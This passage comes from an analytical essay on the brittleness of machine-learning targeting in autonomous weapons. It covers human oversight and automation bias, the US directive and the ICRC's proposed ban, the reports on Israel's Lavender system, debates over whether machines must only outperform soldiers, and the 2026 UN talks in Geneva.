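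The same problem limits the use of backup systems. Lohn explains that car makers can meet a strict safety level by combining two less reliable components, as long as they fail independently. If two independent classifiers are each wrong in 1% of cases, both will be wrong in only one case in 10,000. But if both learned from the same pictures of tanks on sand, then when one is wrong, the other may almost always be wrong too. A classifier and a heat sensor would probably make a better pair than two classifiers.

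### A person as fail-safe

Scharre proposes keeping a person in control of each attack wherever possible, because he argues that the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how long it takes someone to notice and stop it. He does not claim that people are more accurate in general.

Suppose a faulty weapon attacks a wrong target every ten seconds. If an operator has to approve each attack, a careful operator can stop the first one. If the operator only supervises and needs a minute to understand the problem and intervene, the weapon attacks about six wrong targets. If nobody can contact the weapon, it may continue until it runs out of ammunition.

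This works only if the operator notices the mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject the advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for automation bias and distrust of AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence in their own ability, and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected the results.

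These participants were members of the public, and the results compare people with different backgrounds, so they don't show how training would affect soldiers. But the results suggest that brief familiarisation may not be enough, and that operators need to learn how the system fails. The directive requires training on a system's limitations but doesn't specify how much.

In another, more worrying experiment that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) asked people in a simulation to decide whether briefly shown figures were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

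The pictures in that experiment were deliberately ambiguous, and nobody told the participants that the advice was random, so they had some reason to take it seriously. Brittle systems often fail on pictures that people find easy, such as a cow on a beach. An operator who looks at a clear video before seeing the software's label should catch many such errors, but is less likely to catch errors in radar images, which even a trained analyst may find hard to read.

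Human operators can also get bored. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was supposed to take over if the car's software failed, but she was looking at her phone. An operator who has approved 500 correct targets may pay just as little attention to the next one.

An army can measure how often operators catch the software's mistakes by planting known mistakes in exercises. Suppose the software proposes a wrong target in 5% of cases. If operators catch 90% of these mistakes, 0.5% of all proposals are wrong targets that get through. If they catch only 20%, the figure is 4%. The exercise should be as fast and repetitive as real operations, because operators would probably catch more mistakes in a quiet test room.

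The directive supports this kind of test. Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewing officials must verify that the weapon, its controls and its training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. But "appropriate" has no numerical definition, so an operator who catches 20% of mistakes would not clearly violate the directive.

### Proposals for stricter validation

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think existing rules are too vague for weapons that use machine learning. They point out that the directive does not define a "substantial" change to a model or specify how often to re-evaluate a model that engineers keep retraining. A developer could therefore make 20 small updates, each too minor to require a new review, and end up with a very different model.

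One proposal would require extra oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning and helps to select targets or apply force, even if a person makes the final decision. This would include decision-support systems such as Maven. The directive covers software that suggests targets only when it is part of a weapon, and it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review.

The most relevant of the five recommendations to brittleness is a set of international validation standards. These would include minimum performance when conditions change and records of failures discovered after deployment. A voluntary group of states would keep revising the standards, and each government would test its own weapons without revealing sensitive details. The group could also coordinate audits and verify that members comply.

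This might attract states that would not let foreigners test their weapons. It could also give smaller armed forces better test methods than they could develop alone. But governments might limit the audits to what they were willing to reveal, and could leave the group when the standards became inconvenient.

The other recommendations are to ban AI from nuclear launch decisions, ban AI systems that give orders to soldiers, clarify when civilian AI facilities become lawful military targets, and have research institutions declare their limits on military work. The two bans would limit the damage from a brittle system by keeping it out of some decisions.

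### The best case for the directive

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having rules, but considers it an inadequate response to the risks. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary who approved the 2023 version, said it would help keep the United States a global leader in safety and in developing and deploying new systems (Edwards, 2023).

A better defence than Hicks's is that severe failures take very few trials to discover, even though proving that a weapon almost never fails takes thousands. If a program is wrong 75% of the time from a new angle, the chance that it passes five independent trials from that angle is about one in 1,000. A classifier that relies on sand to recognise tanks would fail almost immediately if testers put some tanks on grass. The hard part is thinking of the right conditions to test, and the directive requires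 testers to consider realistic environments and what an enemy might do.

Its rules also deal with failures that testers did not foresee. Monitoring can reveal new problems, and the service must be able to reprogram the software quickly. Commanders may not simply send a weapon into conditions outside its approval. Many of the failures in earlier sections followed a known change, such as a new hospital, sensor or region, and rules like these would probably have caught most of those failures before anyone relied on the system.

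The lack of a fixed numerical standard can be an advantage too. A 1% error rate might be acceptable for a ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea, where the alternative may be losing the crew, but it could be unacceptable for a drone attacking vehicles in a city. Officials can set a suitable standard for each weapon and include human supervision where it helps, without requiring it where a person would be too slow.

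This defence is strongest for weapons used where there are few civilians and an operator can stop them. It is weaker for a drone that searches a town without contact with its operator, because monitoring may reveal the first serious mistake only after people have died. It also depends on officials being willing to reject a weapon that commanders want urgently, and those officials now face more pressure to approve such weapons. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for a new command to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

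## The proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

The US directive leaves officials to decide which autonomous weapons are reliable enough to use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants a treaty that would settle part of that question for every state. It proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and those that target people. States could keep other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use.

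Under the proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A hotel that houses troops for a week is a lawful target during that week, but an autonomous weapon could not attack it, because the troops might leave between the weapon's launch and its strike. This limit would also have prohibited the Russian drone attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whether or not the drone's behaviour was predictable.

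The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes these limits as close to what armed forces already do. Apart from mines, most autonomous weapons attack objects such as missiles and radars in places without civilians, and a person supervises almost all of them. The ICRC's definition excludes decision-support systems and drones that only steer themselves to a target a person has marked, so the treaty would not affect most attack drones in Ukraine.

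### The legal argument

The ICRC bases the ban on unpredictable weapons on existing law, mainly Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have to judge whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects its target after activation, so its user must judge beforehand every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation.
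2. Under the principle of distinction, they may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time.
3. The law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, which an army can carry out even with a lawful weapon.
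4. Attackers must take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify targets, avoid excessive civilian harm, and cancel an attack if the target turns out not to be military.
5. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
6. If nobody can understand, predict or explain what a weapon will attack, its users and reviewers cannot make these judgments. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing".

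The ICRC thinks machine learning makes autonomous weapons more likely to be unpredictable, because people may be unable to tell how an opaque system will behave. It is especially concerned about systems that change after launch and about swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. It concludes that unpredictable autonomous weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

The fourth step is open to dispute. The ICRC says that instructions given before an attack are not enough alone, because the duty to cancel continues during the attack. But the law requires only what is feasible, and nobody can recall an artillery shell either. The main difference is that a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for much longer, and a school bus can arrive in the meantime.

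Brittleness also undermines the Protocol's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. A similar presumption covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as a house. A classifier can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data. If low confidence is a weapon's only sign of doubt, the presumption may never take effect.

A weapons review can be no more reliable than its evidence, and tests provide little evidence about conditions they do not cover. Some states may also not review weapons properly. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate said that some parties to the Protocol lack effective review procedures, while some states outside it have them.

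### Does a weapon that sometimes fails count as unpredictable?

Every weapon sometimes fails, so a ban on unpredictable weapons needs a narrower test than the possibility of failure. In a paper for the expert group, the ICRC (2019) called the consequences of autonomous weapons unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and the time and place of the attack. The user of a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles has the same uncertainty, even if the gun is perfectly accurate. This uncertainty is a good reason to limit where and how long a weapon operates, but it cannot distinguish the weapons the ICRC would ban from those it would allow.

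Random error does not separate them either. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aim point. Nobody knows where the next shell will land, but the crew can work out the area where nearly all of them will land and check it for civilians. The ICRC's 2025 paper says that people can describe the behaviour of complex swarms only with probabilities, and that it is doubtful a commander could anticipate their effects. Probabilities cannot be the whole problem, because artillery crews also rely on them and that does not make artillery unlawful.

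The argument is much stronger when the probabilities are unknown. In Shaya's tests, a radar network's accuracy fell from 97% in familiar scenes to 23% in new ones. A commander who knew only the first figure could not have estimated the second. He also could not mark out the dangerous area as a gun crew can, because the errors depend on which objects and backgrounds the network confuses.

Arthur Holland Michel (2021) describes failures of this type in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. An army can expect that incomplete, false or unfamiliar data will sometimes cause accidents, but it cannot predict exactly when or how. This makes it harder for a commander to claim afterwards that an accident was unforeseeable. But he cannot work out whether to expect one accident or fifty just from knowing that they will happen, and he needs at least a rough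 estimate to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

The requirement that people can explain a weapon's effects is harder to defend. A navy might test a classifier on thousands of ships and establish a reliable error rate for certain waters, even though nobody can explain how the network tells the ships apart. Read strictly, the ICRC's wording would bar the navy from using the classifier, but a looser reading would only require the navy to explain which ships trigger an attack and under what conditions. The word "sufficiently" allows either reading, so what the ban covers would depend on how states interpret it.

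In a more precise example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon without knowing which objects, other than enemy military vehicles, could trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. On a road with civilian traffic, this would rule out most learned classifiers, because nobody can list everything they might mistake for a tank. The same classifiers might be acceptable over open sea, where few other objects are present. The evidence on brittleness therefore supports a ban on using weapons with learned components where users cannot be confident about what will trigger them, but it gives much less support to a ban on all such weapons.

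### Why people are harder targets to recognise

A tank has the same basic shape whatever its crew intends, but fighters without uniforms have no comparable core feature, because their status depends on membership, conduct and intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera could record exactly the same theft whatever his motive. He remains protected if he wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, but if he is helping the other side, soldiers may attack him while he does so.

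A fighter can also gain legal protection from attack within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to defend himself. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like one preparing to shoot. States disagree on what a white flag means. The United States and Canada treat it as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender, so developers from different countries could give the same training image different labels.

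A model that cannot directly detect whether someone is a fighter has to use proxies such as age, sex, movement or a long object in someone's hands. Even a seemingly accurate model makes many mistakes when fighters are rare. Suppose a city has 100,000 adult men, of whom 2,000 are fighters. A model that correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians would flag 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so about 73% of the men it flagged would be civilians.

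In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) trace bias to society, to how developers process data and build models, and to how people use the systems. For example, if nearly all the fighters in the training data are young men, a model will treat being a young man as evidence of being a fighter. More representative data could correct the weight the model gives to sex and age. But if young men really are more likely to be fighters, the model would still mark some men largely because they resemble fighters, which does not make anyone a lawful target.

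The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that large numbers of such weapons could leave no survivors if they cannot recognise surrender or injury, which may violate the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that police, armed groups and criminals could misuse these weapons.

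Proxies matter less where only enemy soldiers are present, as with the reported Ukrainian "Terminator mode", but an instruction to attack everyone does not require the weapon to check for signs of surrender.

### Lavender

Reports about an Israeli system called Lavender show how such proxies might work in practice. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Its cues reportedly included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known fighter and frequently changing phones or addresses. At one point it reportedly marked about 37,000 people as suspected fighters.

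One source said that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider fighters. This is a labelling error rather than a distribution shift. If the model learned from those labels, it would tend to give high scores to police officers and rescue workers with similar communication patterns.

According to the magazine, the army approved wide use of the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. If 10% of the whole list was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The true figure could have been higher. If the checkers used the same broad definition of a Hamas member as the training labels, they would have counted some civilian employees as correctly marked. The war also displaced most of Gaza's population, so many people with no link to Hamas probably had to change their addresses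 or phones, which would have made those cues less reliable.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The error rate and the account of the training data come from anonymous sources, and no independent tests of the system seem to be public.

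Even by the magazine's account, Lavender was a decision-support system, so neither of the ICRC's proposed bans would cover it. But some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Being male was another proxy for being a fighter, so this check would not have caught the error if the system had flagged a male rescue worker. An autonomous weapon searching for fighters in a city would have to make similar inferences without even this brief review.

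### Do machines only have to do better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the debate holds machines to the wrong standard. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It doesn't act out of fear or revenge, and it can quickly combine information from many sensors. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging property.

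If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 5% of cases and a machine does so in 2%. The machine would make 30 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 attacks, so banning it because nobody could explain its decisions would leave more people to be attacked by mistake.

The machine's advantage disappears quickly if it is brittle. Suppose it is wrong 2% of the time in tested conditions and 75% of the time elsewhere, and that soldiers are wrong 5% of the time everywhere. If s is the share of attacks outside the tested conditions, the two are equally accurate when

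2% × (1 − s) + 75% × s = 5%, so s ≈ 4%

The machine is better only if fewer than about one attack in 24 takes place in untested conditions. An army would have to know that share and the soldiers' error rate before it could claim that the machine was safer. Arkin does not claim that existing machines meet his standard, and he has supported a moratorium until they do.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

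Ramos concludes that machines should inform decisions to kill but should not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open sea. He objects to their use in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He says that telling these apart requires an understanding of intent and context that more data or computing power will not provide.

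Ramos's story supports Arkin's view at least as well as his own, because an experienced officer with air support and several sources of information still got it wrong. Ramos says software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. A machine that received only the same three reports would probably have fired too. One incident cannot show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, but it does show one advantage of having people in contact with each other. Ramos remembers a panicked radio call after the shooting, which a drone without a radio link could not have received.

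Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that an enemy could deliberately cause autonomous weapons to make mistakes that no attentive soldier would make. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could see no difference, but a neural network labelled it an ostrich. Comparing the average error rates of soldiers and machines can miss this risk, because the machine's rate may rise sharply once the enemy finds its weakness.

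Decoys and camouflage have long fooled people too. The alterations in the school-bus experiment required detailed knowledge of the network and direct control of the image, but the Marines who hid under a cardboard box had neither and still got past the robot. Arkin's standard is reasonable only if testers measure the machine's error rate while people are actively trying to deceive it.

### Is a new treaty necessary?

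Russia argues that existing law is enough. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm covered by the law of war. He wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

This objection is fairly strong against the ban on unpredictable weapons. If using such a weapon is already an indiscriminate attack, as the ICRC says, a treaty would largely repeat existing law. The ICRC (2026) replies that a treaty would give developers and users clarity, and that states have banned weapons before their harm became widespread, as they did with blinding lasers. Clarity would be useful, since a weapon that relies on machine learning can be unpredictable in a way its users don't notice. The objection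 is weaker against the other two parts of the proposal, because the treaty would forbid using autonomous weapons for some attacks on people and temporary military objectives that existing law allows.

Another objection is that a ban would make attacks less precise. An army that cannot use an autonomous drone may use artillery instead and destroy the houses around its target. This is a serious drawback where jamming prevents an operator from guiding the drone. But the ICRC's proposal would still allow drones to steer themselves to marked targets and, within limits, to find and attack tanks. Precision would be lost mainly in attacks on people and on vehicles that only sometimes serve a military purpose, where a drone may precisely hit a target that it was wrong to choose.

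### What the draft text says about reliability and data

The United Nations expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft would prohibit using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires in the circumstances. This prohibition is narrower than the ICRC's proposal, which would also ban certain designs.

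The rest of the draft contains measures that address brittleness more directly:

- States should test weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review changes that significantly affect how the weapons identify and select targets.
- They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, for example through learning during an operation, without human intervention.
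- They should reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets.

Most of these provisions use "should" rather than "must". The draft sets no maximum error rate and no standard for how closely training data must match the place of use.

According to the ICRC's working paper, the July 2026 draft went further on reliability. It called for tests in realistic and varied environments and for adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions, and it listed traceability and explainability as requirements. But it did not ban attacks on people, and it dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

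At the group's last session, delegates argued over how much reliability to require. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the requirements, and the United Kingdom wanted "sufficiently". Such a qualifier is reasonable because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but without a threshold each state can decide what is adequate. Mexico wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine wanted to make reducing bias a duty, with "must" in place of "should". According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said nobody should read the final report as requiring states to share training data. Without access to that data, other states would have little chance of checking whether it covered the conditions in which a weapon's owner planned to use it.

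The group adopted a final report in September after further changes. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States and Russia removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

### The outcome in Geneva

The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The conference ended early on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The expert group will also recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to Anews.

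Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, says around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Conference president Julien Thöni said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate.

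Reports differ on the positions of France and Germany. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises an article in The Guardian, lists both among 50 states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate. RBC-Ukraine, summarising a later Guardian article, lists both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have supported negotiations without wanting a binding result, or one of the summaries may be wrong. The later article also quotes diplomats who accused Russia of stalling and said the US delegation was looking for a statement everyone could accept.

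Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and urged them to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In October, 163 states had supported that resolution in a General Assembly committee.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single state could block them. States did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that ban and would probably stay out of a similar treaty on autonomous weapons.
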